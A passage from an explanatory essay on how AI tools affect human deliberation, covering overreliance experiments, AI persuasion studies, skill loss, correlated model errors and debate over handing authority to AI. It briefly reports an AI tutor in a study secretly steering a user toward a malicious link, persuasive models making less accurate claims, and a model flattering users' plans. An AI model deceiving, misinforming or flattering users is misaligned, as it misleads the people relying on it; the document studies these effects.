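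OpenAI said that frontier models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. But once an expert reviewed each result and redid the failures, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Even if every result had been correct, the time spent on review would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times. Newer models fail less often, but people would also have to review faster or check less to exceed that limit.

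Lijo also works out how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a fraction q of drafts contain an error, finding an error takes κ minutes on average, correcting it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. Under Lijo's assumptions, checking is worthwhile only if q is above

q† = κ / (c − R),

and the best checking time is then

V* = κ × ln(q / q†).

If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. A person should check for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, but for less than one minute if 1% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished documents will still contain an error. So until the model is good enough to use unchecked, improving it saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

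Higher stakes can cancel this saving. If a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the person with the better model should again check for about 12 minutes. Many of the decisions that people most want to speed up have high stakes, so better models may save less time on them than on routine work.

Trusting a model too much makes the work look faster than it is. With the original stakes, someone who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% will appear to save about 12 minutes, but will lose about 34 on average once missed errors are counted. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer rather than people. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

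It is less clear how much people check AI output in ordinary use. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey in which about three quarters of respondents said they checked it at least some of the time. The paper also cites earlier research in which workers said that lack of time limited their critical thinking. Checking is easy to skip under a deadline because a missed error may not matter until later.

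Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) reports on a survey by the software company Workday in which workers said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, but nearly 40% of the saved time went on rework such as correcting errors and checking facts. In a 2026 Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed US adults, people used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. They reported saving time on 53% of tasks where AI did most of the work and 37% of tasks where it did part. The speedup illusion is a reason to treat all these estimates with caution.

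### Deliberation that lasts for months

Results from the short tasks probably underestimate how much time AI can save over months. A minute spent writing a prompt can cancel the benefit on a five-minute task but hardly matters when the answer replaces a week's reading. AI has already helped people complete evidence reviews in days, though they then have more to check.

It is also unclear whether starting with AI would still narrow people's thinking after several months. The participants in the water experiment had no earlier opinions, nobody to argue with and no time to sleep on the decision. On a real committee, an opponent might raise the argument that the AI left out. But if the committee circulated an AI summary at its first meeting, members might base every later paper on it, which would make the omission harder to notice.

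Memory matters more when people decide long after they read. The participants summarized the documents soon after using them, and even those who had thirty minutes and no AI remembered only about three of the seven. A committee member who votes four months after reading a briefing may have to reread the evidence, which could use up some of the time the briefing saved.

People may also learn when to trust a tool, or they may stop checking it once it has been right several times. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) examines how to measure such changes, which a comparison of average results can miss. A later section discusses lasting effects on people's skills.

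Researchers could study longer deliberation by giving some citizens' panels an AI briefing at the start and giving others the same briefing after members had written down their own views. They could record the total hours each panel spent, including time spent checking, and ask members several months later to explain their decision and the best argument against it.

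## When the tool's conclusion replaces the person's own

Someone who agrees with an AI's recommendation may have weighed the reasons for it or simply accepted it, and an observer often can't tell which. The difference is easiest to study on questions with right answers, because researchers can record what people think before and after they see the AI's answer.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose a person answers 100 questions alone and gets 60 right, while an AI gets 70 of the same questions right. The AI correctly answers 28 of the 40 questions the person got wrong, but misses 18 of the 60 the person got right. If the person can switch to the AI's answers, the final score depends on which answers they switch.

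| How the person uses the AI | Helpful switches (of 28) | Harmful switches (of 18) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Switches half the time in both kinds of case | 14 | 9 | 65 |
| Always switches | 28 | 18 | 70 |
| Makes 75% of helpful and 25% of harmful switches | 21 | 4.5 | 76.5 |
| Makes only helpful switches | 28 | 0 | 88 |

If a is the share of helpful switches the person makes and b the share of harmful ones, the score is 60 + 28a − 18b. Overreliance is b, and underreliance (failing to take good advice) is 1 − a. Someone who switches equally often in both cases scores at most 70, however much they trust the AI. To score higher, they have to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

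Accuracy is a poor measure of substitution, though. A person who always switches to the AI's answer has judged nothing, yet outscores one who switches half the time and may have thought hard about every question. A switch doesn't prove substitution either, because the person may have checked the AI's argument and found it sound. And someone who had only a hunch may stop thinking as soon as the AI agrees with it, but a before-and-after record of their answers would show no influence.

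Reliance can also change with use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* separates a tool's immediate effect on a first-time user from the habituation effect that builds up with repeated use. Of the 274 randomized trials it reviews, only 51 dealt with such changes. Suppose the person who scored 76.5 gets good advice for several months and comes to make 90% of the helpful switches and 80% of the harmful ones. Their score would fall to 70.8, and a trial lasting one afternoon would miss the drop.

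### When the model was unsure

Human judgment is most useful where the AI is likely to be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had reported low confidence. These included questions about long stories, graduate-level science, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. Some people answered the questions alone, while others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

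People who saw the model's suggestions answered 38.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.4% for people working alone. The model alone got 37.7% right, so the people added almost nothing to its accuracy. On the 46 questions the model got right, seeing its answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points, to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, to 24.6%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

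People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The two groups were different people, so the experiment can't show how many gave up a right answer of their own. But it does show that people had trouble recognizing wrong suggestions.

Xu and colleagues think the effect of the suggestions depended largely on how hard they were to check. For a question about a long story, a suggestion could direct readers to the right passage, where they could confirm it. On a tedious logic puzzle, a wrong suggestion gave people an excuse to skip the careful work that would have exposed it. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right.

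In another version of the experiment, the model split each question into parts and asked people to answer the parts it was unsure about. This worked well for questions that needed several separate facts, but it failed on every question about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, the supposed subject of the lesson, so people could have answered all ten correctly without considering whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Comparing their answers before and after AI advice wouldn't reveal that the tool had replaced the question.

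### When expert teams defer

Experts can do much better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament where each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16. On one type of question, the team agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Teams would have scored 77.6% by always picking the better of the two AI answers, which would have required already knowing the right one.

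The teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right one. In about half of all cases, they had no answer or little confidence in their own, and in those cases they took an AI's answer 96% of the time. They still used judgment in choosing among the AIs' answers, and they got better at it. When the AIs disagreed and the team had to choose between them, it picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% later.

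Agreement was a less reliable sign of a correct answer than it seemed. When one of the two AIs gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time. Teams also trusted explanations that quoted the question or repeated its words, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

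On another type of question, an AI could answer for the team without consulting anyone, unless the team had muted it. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team asked to mute it immediately. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of their decisions to mute came later than ideal, when the AI might already have lost them points.

The 1.7% and the 61% in the two studies aren't comparable, because the quiz figure includes only cases where the team started with a right answer. Still, the players had several advantages over most users of AI. They knew the subject, committed to an answer first, argued with teammates, and soon found out which AIs had been right. A city council making a decision about values might have the first three advantages, but it would never find out which AIs had been right.

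### Tests for questions of value

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most research on overreliance uses multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. Nobody can grade the nurse's decision about whether to move away from her mother that way. If an AI's advice changes her mind, she may have noticed something she had missed, or she may have just deferred to the AI.

One test is to ask whether she would also have followed a tool that argued the opposite, as many people might. In an experiment in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), an AI argued against people's answers to two moral dilemmas. In the first, they could divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. In the second, they could stop it by pushing someone off a footbridge. About 32% reversed their answer to the first and 37% to the second.

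In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. High ratings fell on average from 7.5 to 7.0, and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. People found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had made neutral conversation, which suggests they hadn't noticed its aim.

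Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway. The researchers report that this doesn't explain their result, but their comparison scenarios had average ratings close to the middle, which makes them a weak check.

The test is also hard to apply to one person, because the first conversation changes how they hear the second. And failing it isn't always a bad sign. On a close question, a thoughtful person might be persuaded by whichever good argument they heard last, while someone who resists both sides may just be stubborn.

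Another test is whether the nurse can explain and defend her reasons without the tool. This would catch someone who accepted the job only because the AI recommended it, but people can repeat an AI's reasons as easily as its conclusion. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people considered moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted moral norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did, and anyone it persuaded could repeat its explanation. The test could also fail people who have good judgment but explain it badly. The nurse's husband would learn more by raising an objection the AI hadn't covered, because she would have to work out the answer herself.

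A third test is whether she still holds the view some time later. If it fades within days and she has learned nothing new, it probably never convinced her. But a lasting view isn't necessarily her own. In the Hong Kong experiment, the changes were still there two weeks later, although a simple rule based on the starting rating had determined their direction. She may also abandon a well-considered view for a good reason, such as learning what the new job is like.

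### How far AI can move people

Much larger experiments confirm that AI can be persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A month later, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained.

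However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a problem for testing whether someone can give reasons for a new opinion, because they might defend it fluently with several false claims.

People can also change what they do without changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI encourage people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two studies, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. These supporters already agreed with the AI about the cause, but they may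 have signed without deciding for themselves whether signing was the best way to help. Measuring only their opinions would miss that effect on their actions.

In both sets of experiments, people were paid to talk to an AI about a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, giving 3,160 US voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote. Four in ten never encountered the subject. A single open attempt at persuasion moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

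This is reassuring about hidden persuasion in everyday chats, but less so about deliberation tools. People who use such a tool raise the subject themselves and discuss it at length, much like the people who had the single open conversation. Those people could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still shifted their views. Telling users that a tool has a point of view may therefore protect them less than its designers hope.

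AI advice doesn't always change decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. People who first talked to an AI gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to another person gave £28.30, and those who got no advice gave £30.40. These differences were not statistically significant, even though people rated the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice.

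The AI may have had little effect because it mostly agreed with people. It endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When the researchers put the choice directly to the model, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model adapted to its users' views. People who heard their plan praised kept their own conclusion, but the conversation gave them little reason to examine it.

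### Whether deferring can be a reasoned choice

A person might know all this and still decide to defer. If the nurse broke her wrist, she would, with good reason, let a surgeon decide how to set it. In the example with 100 questions, someone who can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones also has a good reason to switch every time, because this raises the score from 60 to 70.

The argument could also apply to values. If an advisor had often pointed out considerations the nurse later agreed she had missed, she would have some evidence that it could do so again. People who know they decide badly when frightened might sensibly leave a decision to a calmer friend.

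This evidence is weak because it consists only of the nurse's later agreement, and the persuasion experiments show that AI can produce agreement in either direction. People's approval is a weak guide when training an advisor for the same reason.

In *AIMED*, a philosophical paper on AI-assisted ethical decisions, Rivelli (2025) argues that an AI's output can never by itself justify a moral claim. Facts alone don't imply moral conclusions, so a person must still choose among rival moral theories, however many the AI has been trained on. Learning from data also requires prior assumptions, which in ethics are themselves value judgments, and applying a principle to a real situation takes the judgment of the people in it. Rivelli adds that a language model "can display an argument, while only a human can assert it", because giving a reason means taking responsibility for it.

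This is a strong argument that some person must answer for the decision. But a person can also answer for a decision to defer. A minister who follows a scientific adviser is still responsible if the advice turns out badly. Rivelli considers the objection that an advanced AI might discover objective moral truths, and replies that anyone who believes this must either give up on accountability or treat AI systems as accountable moral agents. That seems too quick, because a thermometer is a reliable guide to temperature without being accountable for anything, and an AI could in principle be a reliable guide to moral truth. The harder problem is finding out whether it is reliable.

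So deferring can be a reasoned choice, but the reasoning is about whom to trust, and the advisor's conclusion still replaces the person's own. The nurse could tell her husband why she trusts the advisor, but not why they should move. A reason to trust the advisor is enough for setting a wrist. It is much less satisfactory when other people have to live with the decision and deserve an explanation, or when a government consults the public to find out what people think.

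Deference that makes sense for each person can also harm a group. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that each would get right 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. If they all deferred to the same AI, which is right 70% of the time, each would do better, but the majority would be right only 70% of the time. Real voters share sources and prejudices, so the loss would be smaller, but the AI would have to be much better than any single voter to offset that loss.

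### Remedies at the moment of decision

The simplest remedy is to commit to a view before seeing the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative chatbots, reports that in one-off decisions this reduces overreliance more reliably than showing people explanations. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without the AI. This fits the behaviour of the people who accepted wrong answers to tedious puzzles.

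Committing first doesn't always work. The same paper cites a trial with 373 participants in which three remedies of this type didn't reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They were least effective for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. People may also defend a view just because they have stated it, as the quiz teams seem to have done when an AI repeated their mistake.

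Writing an opinion before using the AI takes little time. Users of the Habermas Machine had five minutes to write theirs, which should be enough for most single questions. People who have more time also seem to reason better when they get the AI's help late. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that such remedies often make tools less pleasant to use, so people in a hurry may turn them off.

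Listing sources takes even less of people's time, mostly because they usually don't read them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources, although they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers made sure the sources were good. If readers judge a source by its name, a tool could make bad advice look respectable by listing reputable sources that don't support it.

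A tool can also ask questions before it gives answers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes questions about what the user wants from questions that make the user reason about the AI's claims. For example, an AI could ask the nurse how much she wants to earn so that it can tailor its advice, or it could ask her what would have to be true for the advice to be right, which could help her find a flaw in it. There is evidence that questions of the second type help people recognize flawed claims.

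Even questions meant to provoke thought differ in how well they help people catch errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts on people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. People missed the fewest errors with a prompt about the plan's assumptions and the most with a "what if" prompt. Imagining other scenarios may have distracted them from checking the plan in front of them. The reflection chatbot described earlier took seven minutes, which gives a rough idea of the time such questions would add.

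People could also hear from advisors who disagree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time, and answered again. Three advisors improved accuracy compared with one, but five gave no further benefit. When the AIs mostly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused.

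On questions of value, a tool could present one advisor for each side. If each conversation took about eight minutes, as in the persuasion experiments, hearing both would take about a quarter of an hour. One advisor might still argue better than the other, and whichever spoke last might have an advantage. A citizens' panel could test for an effect of order by randomly assigning half its members to hear the advisors in the opposite order. If the two halves reached different conclusions, the panel would know that the order had influenced them. The same test is a practical way to find out whether people, as a group, would have followed a tool that argued the opposite.

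Writing down a view, answering questions and hearing both sides would add about 28 minutes to a decision. The nurse could easily fit this into her two evenings. A council member who has to vote in ten minutes would probably do best to write down their view in a sentence or two, then ask the AI for the strongest argument against it.

### Keeping AI out of the justification

Rivelli proposes a stricter rule for public decisions. It comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovery, which is how a scientist arrives at an idea, and justification, which is how the scientist shows that it is right. AI may help people discover options, but people may not treat its output as a reason for choosing one. Rivelli's method, AIMED, applies this rule in four stages:

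1. Text-analysis software maps what people have written about the problem, and AI helps a team interpret the results.
2. A small group of experts chooses a moral principle, such as precaution, and works with a language model to turn it into several competing proposals. Each proposal is a set of step-by-step rules.
3. A committee of different people debates the proposals without AI. It can amend them or reject them all, and it must record its reasons and any dissent.
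4. After the rules take effect, officials monitor the results, and revise or withdraw the rules if things don't go as expected.

In the kidney reform, for instance, an AI might have drafted two sets of rules, one giving more weight to years of life gained and the other to waiting time. The committee would then have had to choose between them without AI and write down why.

The danger is that the committee simply approves what the AI produced. Rivelli answers that several competing proposals force people to compare them, that explicit rules are easier to criticize than a persuasive essay, and that members must write their own justification. The point about explicit rules fits the evidence that people catch more errors when checking is easy. The argument for competing proposals is weaker, because participants in the study by Xu and colleagues also saw two competing answers and still adopted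 a suggestion most of the time when the model was wrong.

A committee also can't choose an option it hasn't seen. If the AI misses the most important issue, as it did when it turned a case of deception into questions about gardening, a careful debate about its proposals may not reveal the omission. The experts could reduce this risk by writing at least one proposal before they consult the AI. Members might also copy their reasons from the AI's drafts, and a written record alone would not prevent that. Questions from the public about those reasons would be a better test.

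Rivelli expects the method to be faster than ordinary deliberation but reports no trial of it. The rule limits the saving, because AI can speed up discovery but not the committee's debate. In the earlier example, a tool that sped up discovery tenfold cut a 24-month process to about 11 months. If the new committee needed an extra month to study the proposals, the process would take about 12 months, half the original time.

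## Long-term dependence on AI for thinking

Rivelli's method relies on a committee that can debate proposals without AI. If its members let AI do most of their other reading and writing, they may gradually get worse at debating without it. No experiment described here followed people for years to test this. The best evidence comes from sessions of about an hour or less, in which some people had AI help and then lost it.

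### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind. In the first, 354 people in the United States worked through 15 fraction problems. About half of them had GPT-5 available for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants weren't penalized for wrong answers and could skip any problem, so skipping was a sign of giving up.

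The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people and a better design. In the third, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The table shows how people did on the final three problems, after the researchers excluded people who failed basic checks.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | d | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | d |
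|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the remaining people without AI were probably more skilled than the remaining people with it. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test alone first, and the exclusions were almost equal between the groups. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

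Giving up explains at most about half of the gap in solve rates in each experiment. In the first, people who had used AI had a solve rate 17 percentage points lower than the others, but a skip rate only 9 points higher. The rest of the gap came from problems they tried and got wrong, perhaps because they had copied answers while the others practised.

The harm also depended on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the hint users may have been more motivated, although the groups had similar scores on the test beforehand.

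Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also measured performance immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

### Which kinds of help preserve learning

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, studied 124 people who used clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes at the start and again at the end. During the 20 minutes in between, two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point to learn from a simulated AI where one object belonged. The AI was always right.

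People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those who could buy expensive hints and 1.32 for those who could buy cheap ones. The evidence for these differences is weak. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but the group with cheap hints took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without AI.

The share of time people spent working before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of hints they bought didn't. Each extra minute of working alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy puzzles might both wait longer and learn more. People's scores with AI also overestimated how well they did later without it, so a committee's chair couldn't safely judge what members can do alone from their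 assisted work.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this half scored about four points lower (Cohen's d = 0.74), with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The programmers with AI also weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

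The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
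| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed over all the work, and learned much more. These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach, but the pattern fits the other two studies.

### From fractions to values

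Unlike a fraction problem, the nurse's decision about moving to another city has no right answer and no method for finding one. And unlike the programmers, who were learning something new, she has decades of practice at making choices, which a few conversations with AI are unlikely to undo.

Some of what the experiments measured still matters for her decision. She has to keep thinking when the question is uncomfortable and notice when she doesn't understand something. A council member also has to follow a long argument, so the reading experiment is probably the closest to real deliberation.

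There is little direct evidence on moral questions. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a small pilot study, found that people reached broadly similar judgments whether they were required, allowed, or forbidden to use AI. Those who actually used it seemed to consider more perspectives. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral ratings described earlier, Teng and colleagues found that the chatbot's effect had grown two weeks later, but a lasting change in people's judgments doesn't show that they have become worse at judging.

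Records of everyday use show what people do with AI, but not whether they are becoming more able to do it alone, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Fan concludes that we can't tell from existing measurements whether AI is eroding people's skills across the population. A better study would link people's usage records, with their consent, to tests taken without AI, and vary whether the AI gave them answers, hints or feedback.

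### When everyone asks the same few models

Even if each person keeps their skills, a group may suffer if its members all start from the same advice. Suppose a plan has a serious flaw that each of ten committee members has a 20% chance of noticing. If they read the plan independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will notice it. If they all rely instead on one AI briefing that has a 50% chance of catching the flaw, that chance falls to 50%, even though the AI is more likely to catch it than any single member. If they read the plan first and then consult the AI, the chance rises to about 95%.

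Using different models may not restore the variety. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which different models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, and another study in which models' answers to creativity tasks were much more alike than people's. Likely causes include similar designs and training methods.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for people. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors that all correlate at r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

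n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1.

The 0.77 figure probably overstates how alike the models' reasoning is. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives everyone an error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reasoned differently. The figure also comes from old models.

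Spiro found no sign that people on Metaculus had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. But the comparison used the first forecasts after January 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. It also had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. These forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

There is better evidence that AI advice brings people's choices closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people faced decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations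 compared with people who had no conversation. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

AI also made people more accurate on questions with right answers, so some of this convergence was an improvement. Choices that depended on personal preference converged about as much, but nobody can say whether the new choices were better. A citizens' panel using AI might agree sooner but have fewer members left to argue for an unpopular view.

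Shared knowledge could shrink too. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) assesses a mathematical model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who solve their own problems also add to what everyone knows, as when a programmer posts a solution online where others can find and correct it. If AI solves the problem privately, people share less, and beyond some point a more accurate AI can leave everyone worse off. Public sharing on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, has fallen by 25%. But the model predicts a collapse only if people cut their own effort sharply as AI improves, and nobody has measured by how much they cut it. The model also assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, which is hard to believe now that AI is making mathematical discoveries.

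### Many sensible steps

Suppose a council has AI summarize residents' letters because its staff need six weeks to read them. The summaries are good, so the next year AI also drafts the options, and later it recommends one. Each step saves time and makes sense given the one before. After ten years, the members still vote, but nobody on the staff still writes independent assessments, so the council may have no one who can tell if the advice gets worse.

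Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a whole society could lose control in this way without any AI seeking power. They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because these systems needed people to take part. As AI becomes a cheaper or better replacement for people, employers and officials will be under pressure to use it, and those who refuse will lose out to those who use it.

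The usual ways of correcting the trend would then weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxing their work. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of their gains on influencing voters and governments. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people would coordinate to stop the process, even if they saw it happening.

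The argument is strongest where competition is fierce. A company that keeps slower human staff may lose its customers, but a council can keep a slow public hearing without going out of business. The hearing may still be hard to defend when the council's budget is tight. The argument also includes no measurement of how fast the mechanism works, and a council that notices the problem early could train staff to write assessments again.

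### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how far dependence on AI should go. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reports that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse it that authority. Supporters compare this to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers.

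Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

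Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, has criticized what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will replace people as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in a lecture that people in the industry hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a version of the lecture that gives his own views, Ball expects much AI policy to be made during overlapping emergencies. Mediocre advice helps people most when they are rushed, so each emergency could give them another sensible reason to delegate their thinking to AI.

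Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he said gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

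The leaders all say in public that people should stay in control, but enough completed tasks can add up to governing. An AI that summarizes the letters, drafts the options and forecasts their effects has completed only three tasks, but it may leave the council with little to decide. The comparison with cars is also limited, because crash statistics show whether a car drives safely, while no such record shows whether a council has divided social care money fairly. Wang's and Altman's position also has a gap, because people who keep the final vote but can no longer assess the advice have only nominal control.

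### Whether this time is different

People have lost skills by relying on tools before, without disaster. Few engineers today could do long division as quickly as their predecessors, but they still build sound bridges. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points to a long history of similar fears, which is a fair reason not to assume the worst.

But an engineer with a calculator still decides what to calculate, and AI can take over that decision too. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that earlier tools mostly affected particular tasks, while language models affect how people speak, see things and reason. Shen and Tamkin write that automation often turns workers into supervisors, who need to recognize mistakes, yet the AI users in their study had learned least about finding errors. So the comparison with calculators is reassuring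 when people use AI to look up rents or add up costs, but much less so when they use it to judge whether an argument is sound.

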